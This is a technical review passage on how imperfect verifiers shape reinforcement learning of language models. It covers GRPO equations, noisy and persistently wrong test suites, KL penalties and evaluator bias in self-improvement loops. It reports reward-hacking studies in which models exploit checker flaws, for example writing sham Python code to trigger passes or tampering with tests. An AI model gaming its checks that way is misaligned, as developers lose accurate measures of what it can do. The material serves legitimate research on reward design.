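2. The checker gives each answer a mark of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail).
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the marks. This gives the answer's advantage.
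4. The algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If six of eight answers pass, the average mark is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each failing answer has −1.73. A wrong answer that passes by mistake gets the same 0.58 as a right answer that passes. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the language model does not change.

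### The equation for the share of wrong answers

Suppose that groups are very large, so that chance plays no part. The average mark is then

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp,$$

and the standard deviation of the marks is $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A right answer passes with probability TPR, so its average advantage is $(\text{TPR}-q)/\sigma = Jp/\sigma$. For a wrong answer it is $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma = -J(1-p)/\sigma$. The gap between the two is $J/\sigma$.

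To see how this gap changes $p$, let a single adjustable number $z$ control the language model's choice between a right and a wrong answer, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For each answer, the algorithm changes $z$ by the learning rate $\eta$ times the advantage times a factor, which is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a right one. Averaging over both kinds of answer gives a change in $z$ of $-\eta J p(1-p)/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

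$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J\,p^2(1-p)^2}{\sigma(p)},$$

where $t$ counts updates.

The coding agent's test suite from earlier passes 90% of good programs and 30% of bad ones, so $J = 0.6$. If half the programs are wrong, $q$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is about 0.49. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, one update lowers $p$ by $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.0625/0.49$, or about 0.77 percentage points. A perfect checker would lower it by 1.25 points.

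Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive when $p$ is between zero and one, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction of change:

- If $J$ is above zero, $p$ falls towards zero.
- If $J$ is zero, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage and $p$ stays where it is.
- If $J$ is below zero, $p$ rises towards one.

Rad and colleagues call the switch at $J = 0$ a phase transition because a tiny change in the checker reverses the outcome. If a checker passes 50% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones, the wrong answers eventually disappear, but if it passes 51% of wrong ones, they eventually take over.

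The relative pass rate $w$ alone does not predict the speed of learning. The stricter suite from earlier, with pass rates of 30% and 10%, has the same $w$ as this one but reduces wrong answers only 41% as fast at $p = 0.5$.

The equation resembles the replicator dynamics of evolutionary theory, in which a type's share grows if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below. GRPO adds a factor of $p(1-p)$, which slows learning when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With a perfect checker, learning is fastest on questions that the model gets right half the time.

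### How fast wrong answers disappear

When $J$ is above zero and $p$ is already small, the equation gives one of two decay rates. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, with false negative rate $\text{FNR} = 1 - \text{TPR}$, then

$$p \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}}{\eta J t}.$$

Without false negatives, $p \approx 4/(\eta^2 J t^2)$, which falls much faster than when there are false negatives. The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the marks. If there are no false negatives, almost every mark is a pass once $p$ is small, so the standard deviation approaches zero and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences. False negatives prevent this by keeping the marks varied.

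The table gives the approximate number of updates that the equation predicts for reducing $p$ from 50%, again with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Checker | J | Down to 10% | Down to 1% | Down to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 53 | 200 | 630 |
| Passes all right and 40% of wrong answers | 0.6 | 74 | 260 | 820 |
| Passes 90% of right and 30% of wrong answers | 0.6 | 93 | 600 | 5,200 |
| Passes 60% of right and no wrong answers | 0.6 | 110 | 890 | 8,300 |

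In small groups, the division no longer magnifies differences without limit. In a group of eight, the advantage of a single failing answer cannot go below −2.65, however rare failures become. Even a perfect checker then gives a decay proportional to $1/t$. When we repeat the calculation for groups of eight, training with the three faulty checkers eventually takes between 1.7 and 2.3 times as many updates as training with the perfect one. This is close to the slowdown of $1/J$ that Rad and colleagues estimate, which means about twice as many updates for a checker with $J = 0.5$.

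Small groups also add randomness. Each update depends on which answers the language model happens to write, so $p$ fluctuates around the predicted path. The typical size of these fluctuations is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them. Rad and colleagues compare them to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. At $J = 0$ only drift remains, and the share of wrong answers can rise or fall randomly even though the marks favour neither right nor wrong answers.

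### "Rate, not fate"

As long as $J$ is positive, $p$ goes to zero in the equation whether the checker is faulty or perfect. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise in the checker affects how fast the model learns but not the final result, so developers can make up for a noisy checker by training for longer.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, using Python programming problems. A program checked each answer with unit tests, then changed some of the marks at random to produce the desired error rates. Training used 10,239 problems, eight answers per group and 1,410 updates. The researchers ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, accuracy was 12.8%.

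| J | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

As the theory predicts, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive, hardly changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. But the experiment doesn't test whether noisy training ends at the same accuracy as training without noise. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would end.

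The two checkers with $J = 0.3$ gave different results. Rad and colleagues relate this to the late decay rates, but by those rates the checker without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. Conditions at the start of training explain the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, the marks from a checker that passes every right answer and 70% of wrong ones have a standard deviation of 0.44. A checker that passes 30% of right answers and no wrong ones gives almost all zeros, with a standard deviation of 0.19. By the equation, a smaller standard deviation makes learning faster, so training with the second checker starts 2.3 times as fast.

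The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was much larger than the equation predicts. Accuracy should initially have changed less than a third as fast as with the checker that passed 70% of wrong answers, and that checker produced a gain of only 1.8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers may explain part of the difference, because the training software marked them as failures regardless of content, which lowered $J$ further. The theory also treats each problem separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them, so training that makes it worse at one problem can also make it worse at others.

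Other experiments show that $J$ does not fully predict how training turns out. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the experimenters reversed the marks on 40% of training questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although that corresponds to a $J$ of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

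Random rewards have a $J$ of zero and should teach a model nothing, yet they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards did not carry over to other model families. One proposed explanation is that the model had already been trained on the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. Another is clipping, a limit on how much a single update can change the probability of an answer, which may amplify the model's existing tendencies. Rad and colleagues show that clipping doesn't affect their equation if updates are small enough, but updates in practice may be larger.

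The arrangement of random errors matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed 10% of the test results in different patterns. The best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when they reversed the results of whole groups, and 0.864 when they reversed the results of individual answers, although $J$ was the same for both patterns. They ran the individual-answer pattern only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it, so the correct groups outweigh the reversed ones on average. Reversing individual answers distorts the comparisons within a group.

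### A penalty for changing too much

Developers often penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much two probability distributions differ. If $p_0$ is the original share of wrong answers and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J\,p^2(1-p)^2}{\sigma(p)} - \beta\,p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right].$$

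The new term pulls $p$ back towards $p_0$, so $p$ settles where this pull balances the effect of the rewards. The steady state lies between zero and $p_0$ when $J$ is positive, and between $p_0$ and one when $J$ is negative. The penalty therefore prevents wrong answers from either taking over completely or disappearing.

Noise now changes the level at which the misaligned share settles, as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose the original language model is wrong half the time and $\eta$ is ten times $\beta$. The misaligned share then settles at 7% with a perfect checker, 14% with the coding agent's suite and 50% with a coin toss. With a suite that passes 30% of good programs and 90% of bad ones, it settles at 86%. Longer training would not close these gaps. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that random errors lower final accuracy when developers use a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

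The equation can have more than one steady state for problems that the original language model almost never solves, although Rad and colleagues state that there is only ever one. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 3,000 attempts, the checker is perfect and $\eta$ is twenty times $\beta$. The equation then has two stable steady states, with about 28% and 99.95% wrong answers, and an unstable one between them at about 91%. Training starts above the unstable state, so the share of right answers rises only from one in 3,000 to about one in 1,900. A model that started below it would reach the steady state with 28% wrong answers under the same rewards and penalty.

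### Competition among equally scored answers

A question can have several right answers, such as programs that solve a task in different ways. If the checker passes them equally often, they have the same average advantage, but GRPO still changes their proportions. The answers that the language model already writes more often receive more updates, which make them even more likely.

Let $y_i$ be the share of right answer $i$ among all right answers. Without a KL penalty, it changes at the rate

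$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J\,p(1-p)}{\sigma(p)}\;y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big).$$

If three programs start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of squares is 38%. The first program's share is above this level and grows, while the other two shrink. As the first program's share grows, the sum of squares rises too, but never above that share. The program that starts most common therefore ends with nearly all the probability, even if another is shorter or easier to maintain, because the checker does not reward those qualities.

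Wrong answers, by contrast, approach equal shares of those that remain, because the language model writes the common ones more often and the algorithm therefore reduces them more often. This slows learning, because no single wrong answer comes up often enough for the algorithm to reduce it quickly. In the full version of the theory, learning starts out ten times slower on a question with ten equally common right answers and ten equally common wrong ones than on a question with one of each.

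The competition comes from GRPO's update rule, not from selection in general. In the two-type model, versions that pass equally often keep their relative shares. Rad and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, only chance changes the relative shares of equally scored answers if developers instead use the natural gradient, an update that corrects for how common each answer already is.

### A wrong answer that always passes

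In the theory, all wrong answers have the same false positive rate. But a real checker can have a persistent false positive, a particular wrong output that it passes every time. Rad and colleagues do not analyse this case, but the competition result suggests that such an output competes with the right answers, because the checker treats it exactly like one, and can win if it starts out more common than each of them.

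Suppose a language model gives four answers to a question.

| Answer | Checker's mark | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer A | Pass | 25% |
| Right answer B | Pass | 20% |
| Wrong answer C | Pass | 30% |
| Wrong answer D | Fail | 25% |

The checker passes all right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.45. As training removes D, the combined probability of the two right answers, A and B, rises from 45% to about 53%. It then falls towards zero as C, the most common passing answer, displaces them, although the pass rate rises throughout. The fall takes many more updates than the rise because C displaces A and B more slowly as D becomes rare, so a short training run might show only the improvement.

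The right answers lose here even though they are more common in total, because the language model divides its probability between two of them. If A and B were the same answer, that answer would start at 45% and win. If the checker also produced false negatives, rejecting right answers 10% of the time but never rejecting C, $J$ for the choice between a right answer and C would be −0.1. If only those two remained, C would take over from any starting share.

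Egashira and colleagues tested a situation close to this one by training language models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a checker that also passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the checker's errors were random instead, they only delayed learning. When the chosen word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model had learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it before sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

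Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, and disappeared during training if they were rare. This fits the prediction that an error must start out common enough to take over, but the test is not exact, because a phrase can appear in both right and wrong answers. A language model can therefore learn to combine the phrase with correct reasoning, which is impossible when the checker's mistake concerns one specific wrong answer.

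### What the result assumes

The language model must give some right answers at the start. When $p$ is one, the equation gives no change, because GRPO cannot reward an answer that the model never writes. A small chance of success may not help much in practice either. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, and the other groups contain no right answers to reinforce.

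The theory also assumes that no new errors arise. GRPO only moves probability between answers that the language model already gives, so wrong answers can disappear permanently. If training on other questions kept introducing errors, $p$ would settle above zero, as it does in the two-type model.

The third assumption is that $J$ stays fixed. If $J$ varies, the equation still gives the direction of change at each moment. In the example with four answers, $J$ falls from 0.45 to zero as the always-passing answer comes to make up nearly all of the wrong ones.

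This happens because the example breaks another assumption, that errors do not depend on which wrong answer the language model gives. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that Rad and colleagues' theory and three similar ones treat errors as independent. But real errors cluster, and Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, where zero means independence and one means the failures always occur together. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of this correlation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that, with the natural errors of real test suites, the share of false positives stayed flat in two of three model families instead of falling to zero.

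Wrong answer keys are an extreme case of errors that depend on the answer. If the key to a mathematics question is wrong, the checker always rejects the right answer and always passes one particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang (2026) used the language model's own mistakes as answer keys in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Methods that correct training for random noise brought no significant improvement. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet developed a counterpart to Rad and colleagues' theory for answer-dependent errors that a language model can learn to exploit.

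## Training on tests that pass the same wrong programs every time

In July 2026, Chuyifei Zhang published *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an experiment on GRPO training with a real test suite that passes the same wrong programs every time.

### Why persistent errors do not average out

Suppose a checker reverses 15% of its marks at random. A correct program then earns an average reward of 0.85 and an incorrect one 0.15. Any single mark may be wrong, but over many attempts correct programs earn far more, so training moves the model towards writing them.

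Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and none of the tests uses a list of negative numbers. A program that starts its running maximum at zero is wrong, but it gets a reward of 1 every time, the same as a correct program. More attempts do not help, because each one gets the same reward. This program has a relative pass rate of one, even if the tests catch most other mistakes.

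### The design of the experiment

Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An existing extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 of these problems for 400 steps. In one arm, a program earned the reward if it passed the original tests. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests instead. Both arms used the same problems, random seeds and training settings, with five runs per arm and no KL penalty.

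The extra tests then scored both sets of models on 292 problems outside the training data, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection called HumanEval+.

Before training, Zhang also audited the original tests by having the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem. Across all problems, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, but about two thirds of the problems had no such false positives.

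Zhang repeated the design with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang preregistered the main questions and the criteria for answering them, fixing both before the relevant data existed, so the answers to these questions are confirmatory. Zhang labels the other findings exploratory because their analysis came after the data, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

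### Confirmatory findings

After 400 steps, the pass rate on the held-out problems was only 0.20 percentage points higher for the models trained on the extra tests than for those trained on the original tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The margin is generous, though, because training raised the models' pass rates by only about two points overall (2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 1.5 points would have been most of that gain, and even 0.75 points would have been more than a third of it. The experiment therefore rules out a large fall in ability, but weak tests may still prevent a good part of the improvement that training could achieve.

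False positives did not become more common either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the DeepSeek model their share fell slightly.

To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang preregistered 12 new runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models. The main measure, the share of groups in which every passing program was a false positive, did not clearly rise in any run. The evidence is weaker for Llama than for DeepSeek, because the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points. All 12 runs also used the same 250 problems as before.

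The audit predicted well which problems would produce false positives during training. The table gives the rank correlation between the audit's results and the false positives in training. A correlation of 1 would mean the audit had put the problems in exactly the right order. The table also compares the problems the audit flagged with the rest.

| Model | Rank correlation with the audit | Extra false positives among rewarded programs on flagged problems |
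|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 43.8 points |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 45.6 points |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.70 | 34.4 points |

False positives made up 45.9% of Qwen's rewarded programs on flagged problems and 2.1% on the others. The correlation hardly changed when Zhang controlled for problem difficulty. The 18 worst of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of all false positives, so developers could use such an audit to decide which tests to repair first.

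### What the weaker tests rewarded

The remaining findings on the Qwen model are exploratory. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher under the original tests than under the extra tests, with no corresponding difference in held-out ability, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model.

Some of the extra tests are faulty, so a correct program can fail them. In one problem, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution behind the extra tests has a bug, so the expected answer for the string "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. Correct programs fail nearly half of the extra tests for this problem. Other tests use inputs that the problem rules out, or depend on details that it doesn't specify.

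Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong programs. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the false positives cluster on a few problems. The share was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Zhang examined every case because two planned spot checks of the labels had failed before training began.

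The share of definitely wrong programs was 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, though Zhang checked the Llama cases least thoroughly. For DeepSeek, one preregistered criterion was a share of at least 10%, so the finding that the share passed that threshold is confirmatory. In the Qwen runs, definitely wrong programs made up about 7% of all programs the original tests rewarded.

It is unclear whether the weak tests did more harm on some kinds of problem than on others. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems where the audit had found false positives, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests finished 1.6 points ahead of those trained on the weak tests. But five problems accounted for 60% of that difference, and DeepSeek finished 1.4 points lower with the extra tests than with the weak ones.

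### Selecting existing errors or learning to exploit the tests

A model may already write some wrong programs that pass the tests, in which case the tests select errors that existed before training. Or the model may learn to exploit the tests, writing such programs more and more often and perhaps using the same trick on new problems.

Several exploratory observations in Zhang's experiment support selection as the explanation. False positives were about as common in the first steps as later, and they occurred on the same problems throughout. On 11 problems with persistent false positives, Zhang collected new programs from the three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11 problems, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. Combining the three models' results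 in other ways changes that count to seven or ten. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on one trick. A search for known signs of test hacking found none.

The comparison with untrained models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the trigger phrases that Egashira and colleagues studied also existed before training, and some still became dominant. It is more informative that false positives did not increase.

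Wrong programs that pass the tests could have become more common, because the rewards sometimes favoured them. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. In groups where right and wrong programs both passed, the competition among equally scored answers described earlier could let a common wrong program displace the right ones. That may not have happened because the wrong programs were so varied, or because the models changed so little in 400 steps.

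*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a contrasting case. Its training environment let models cheat by tampering with the tests, and Gupta and Joshi report that 1.2% of the examples used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning contained this cheating. They then measured how often solutions exploited the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark outside the training environment. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. Such large increases and the spread to new tasks would be expected if models learn to exploit tests.

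### Comparison with random errors

Zhang cites the finding by Plesner and colleagues that training tolerates up to 15% random errors with little loss. A later version of their paper reports more runs in which they reversed the results of whole groups. At error rates of up to 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without added errors, and at 30% it was about two points lower. These are estimates from a few runs, and at 20% the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, the best score fell by about eight points.

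Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiment does not model persistent blind spots. Their checker with no added errors used MBPP's own three tests per problem, in which Zhang found persistent false positives. They therefore measured the effect of adding random errors to a checker that already had persistent ones, and their results cannot show what the persistent errors do.

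### Why injected errors did more damage

Egashira and colleagues also built persistent errors into their arithmetic checker, but these did much more harm. The table gives the accuracy of two models after training with different checkers. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of questions correctly.

| Checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
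| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Model size probably doesn't explain the contrast with Zhang's result. The collapse occurred in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, hardly larger than Zhang's, and Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 32 billion.

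The number of training steps does not explain the difference either. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50 with a checker that accepted approximate answers, whereas Zhang saw no growth in 800 steps. But a training step can change some models more than others. With a correct checker, Egashira and colleagues' models improved by at least 65 percentage points, compared with about two in Zhang's experiment. A model that changes quickly has more opportunity to learn bad behaviour.

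A checker's errors can be strong because they are frequent or because they reliably reward wrong answers. Frequency does not explain the difference in outcomes, because a checker with a very low false positive rate at the start could still cause collapse. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted approximate answers only if they erred in one direction. It passed fewer wrong answers at first than a checker that accepted errors in both directions, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate.

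How reliably a wrong answer passes matters more. When the word "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the model no longer exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. But the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment passed every time, so low reliability cannot be why they failed to spread.

The pattern of the errors is the most plausible explanation. Writing "python" earned a reward on every question, so learning to do it on one question helped the model on the next. A gap in the tests for one MBPP problem rewards a particular mistake on that problem, but usually not on others. To exploit such gaps in general, a model would have to guess what each hidden test suite leaves out.

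Some of Egashira and colleagues' other experiments support this explanation. A checker that passed any answer of a certain length usually only delayed learning, because the models found most of the chosen lengths hard to hit. A version of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions never wrote the word "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their review that the harm depends mainly on whether a model can find an error and reproduce it. Still, the experiments of Zhang and of Egashira and colleagues differ in tasks, models and amount of learning as well as in their errors, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the pattern.

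### Larger models and longer tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, ran a similar comparison at a larger scale. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix problems in whole software projects. At least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed the tests were wrong. The researchers wrote 493 new tests, which caught about a quarter of these wrong fixes, and trained the model with and without the new tests.

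Training reward on the affected tasks fell by 13 points with the new tests. It fell by about as much when the researchers used the new tests to re-mark fixes from the model trained without them, so the drop came mostly from stricter marking rather than a change in what the model wrote. Scores on held-out tasks did not change detectably. However, about three quarters of the known false positives still passed, so the researchers tested only a partial repair.

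Tests that rejected correct fixes had a clearer effect than tests that accepted wrong ones. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced or repaired tasks with tests that rejected correct fixes, held-out scores rose by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on another.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also improved a model with better tests. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, they trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competitive programming problems, using new tests designed to catch nearly correct programs. This raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, from 65.4% to 67.8% before they changed the reward formula. They give no margin of error, but the gain is larger than the upper bound in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment. Better tests may have helped more here because the model was larger and the problems were harder.

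Chuyifei Zhang limits the conclusions to short tasks and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Longer programs leave more room for behaviour that no test covers. Zhang cites SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, on which a measure of reward hacking rose by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. If larger models learn to exploit natural gaps in tests, Zhang expects false positives to become more frequent during training, or to make up all the passing programs in a growing share of groups.

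## Loops that settle on the scorer's own error

The false positives in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment were specific to particular problems, so a model that learned one gained nothing on other problems. A scorer can also be wrong in the same direction everywhere, like a judge who prefers answers that are slightly too long. Several models of such loops predict that the loop will then converge on whatever the scorer rates highest. The misaligned share settles at a level that depends on the size of the scorer's error.

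### Growth regret

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao reuse the setting from Brennan and colleagues' work on rules of conduct. In each generation, one of two actions is rewarded, and only the instances that chose it reproduce. If action A is rewarded 60% of the time and action B the rest, the fastest-growing lineage is the one in which 60% of instances choose A.

Let $x$ be the share of a lineage's instances that choose A, and $x^*$ the best share. Growth regret is the average log growth that the lineage loses per generation by choosing $x$ instead of $x^*$:

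$$R(x^*, x) = x^*\log\frac{x^*}{x} + (1-x^*)\log\frac{1-x^*}{1-x}.$$

This is the KL divergence between the world's probabilities and the lineage's behaviour, and it measures how much growth the lineage loses by acting on the wrong probabilities. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the true probability divided by the one the lineage acts on, then averages these logarithms according to how often the outcomes occur. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

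### Searching for the wrong target

Suppose A used to yield a reward 40% of the time and now does so 60% of the time. An agent starts at the old optimum of 0.4, and an evaluator guides it towards a target $\hat x$. One generation goes as follows.

1. The agent creates $n$ variants of itself. Each closes a random fraction of the distance to the target, up to a maximum of $\rho$.
2. The evaluator keeps the variant nearest to the target.
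3. That variant learns, which closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining distance.
4. The world rewards A or B, and lineages grow or shrink accordingly.

If $U_t$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between zero and one, the first three steps give

$$x_t - \hat x = (1-\lambda)(1-\rho U_t)(x_{t-1} - \hat x).$$

The best share $x^*$ does not appear in this equation. Search and learning therefore take the agent to the evaluator's target, wherever that lies. Lo and Zhao prove three things about a target that differs from the true optimum:

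- The measured regret, $R(\hat x, x_t)$, falls to zero exponentially. It falls exactly as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, and more variants make it fall faster.
- The agent's true regret approaches $R(x^*, \hat x)$, which is above zero.
- If part of the population already behaves in the best way, the true regret of the whole population eventually falls to zero, at the exponential rate $2R(x^*, \hat x)$.

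The paper's baseline has one variant per generation, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. If the evaluator's target is 0.5, measured regret falls at a rate of about 0.82 per generation, so a typical generation removes 56% of it. After about six generations, 1% is left. True regret falls from 0.081 to about 0.020 and stays there. The share of instances that would have to switch actions to reach the best split, which we can count as the misaligned share, falls from 20% to 10%.

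Even the flawed evaluator improves the agent here, because its target lies between the old optimum and the new one. With a target of 0.3, true regret would rise to 0.19 and the misaligned share to 30%. With a target of 0.7, the agent would reach the best split after about three generations and then overshoot it, ending with a true regret of 0.023. In all three cases, the measured score would improve throughout.

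With ten variants per generation instead of one, measured regret falls by 76% each generation. Adding more variants cannot raise this reduction above 80%, because a single variant closes at most half of the distance. Lo and Zhao also let the agent choose how many variants to create. An agent that maximises speed creates as many as its resources allow. In the baseline, an agent that minimises total cost creates five if each variant costs 5% as much as a generation of learning. With a target of 0.5, true regret ends at 0.020 however many variants the agent chooses.

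### Correction through real outcomes

In the baseline, one instance in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses A 60% of the time. Once the agent has settled at 0.5, this correct lineage grows about 2% faster per generation than the agent's. The population's true regret therefore eventually falls at a rate of only 0.040 per generation, a twentieth of the rate at which measured regret fell.

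The correct lineage starts as one in 10,000 of the population and needs about 450 generations on average to reach half. Smaller mistakes take longer to correct. With a target of 0.59, reaching half would take more than 40,000 generations, though the mistake would do less harm in the meantime.

This correction requires a lineage that already behaves correctly, because the model has no mutation to create one later. Growth must also depend on real outcomes, and in many self-modification loops it does not, because developers give computing resources to the versions with the best scores. If growth followed the evaluator's target, with A succeeding half the time, the correct lineage would shrink by about 2% per generation relative to an agent at 0.5. Help from people who can recognise aligned instances, as in Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, could provide the independent feedback that such a loop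 lacks.

### Retraining on outputs that a verifier accepts

Developers often train a model on its own outputs after filtering out the bad ones. Without a filter, repeated retraining can make the model steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of a filter on linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs by giving each input a coefficient. In the paper's set-up, the problem splits into independent problems with one unknown number each, so a single number is enough to show how the loop works.

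Let $\theta^*$ be the true value of this number and $\theta_k$ the model's estimate in round $k$. The model generates synthetic observations by adding noise to $\theta_k$, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A verifier accepts an observation if it lies within $h$ of $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". The next estimate is the average of the accepted observations. The verifier's bias $b$ is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$.

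Let $d_k = \theta_k - \theta_c$ be the estimate's distance from the centre. The average of a normal distribution with its tails cut off has a known formula, which gives

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \frac{\phi(h+d_k)-\phi(h-d_k)}{\Phi(h-d_k)-\Phi(-h-d_k)} + \text{sampling error},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point.

If the estimate is above the centre, the verifier cuts off more high observations than low ones, which lowers the average. If the estimate is below the centre, the average rises. The fraction is zero only at $d_k = 0$, so the only fixed point is $\theta_c$. As in Lo and Zhao's equation, the true value does not appear.

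The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $d_k$ gives the speed of convergence. It equals the variance of the accepted noise, which is below one because the verifier removes extreme values, and it is largest when the estimate is at the centre. With $h = 2$ the derivative is at most 0.77, so each round leaves at most 77% of the distance. A stricter verifier with $h = 1$ leaves at most 29% and a more lenient one with $h = 3$ leaves up to 97%, but the estimate converges to the same point in all three cases.

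The sampling error shrinks as the number of accepted observations grows. The estimate converges to $\theta_c$ if that number keeps rising from round to round, but keeps fluctuating around $\theta_c$ if the number stays constant. Without a verifier, the estimate wanders because nothing pulls it in any direction.

A verifier that rejects errors in only one direction has no centre for the estimate to settle on. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects only values that are too high, the estimate eventually reaches arbitrarily low values. By analogy, a judge who penalises answers that are too long but never those that are too short might make answers shorter every round.

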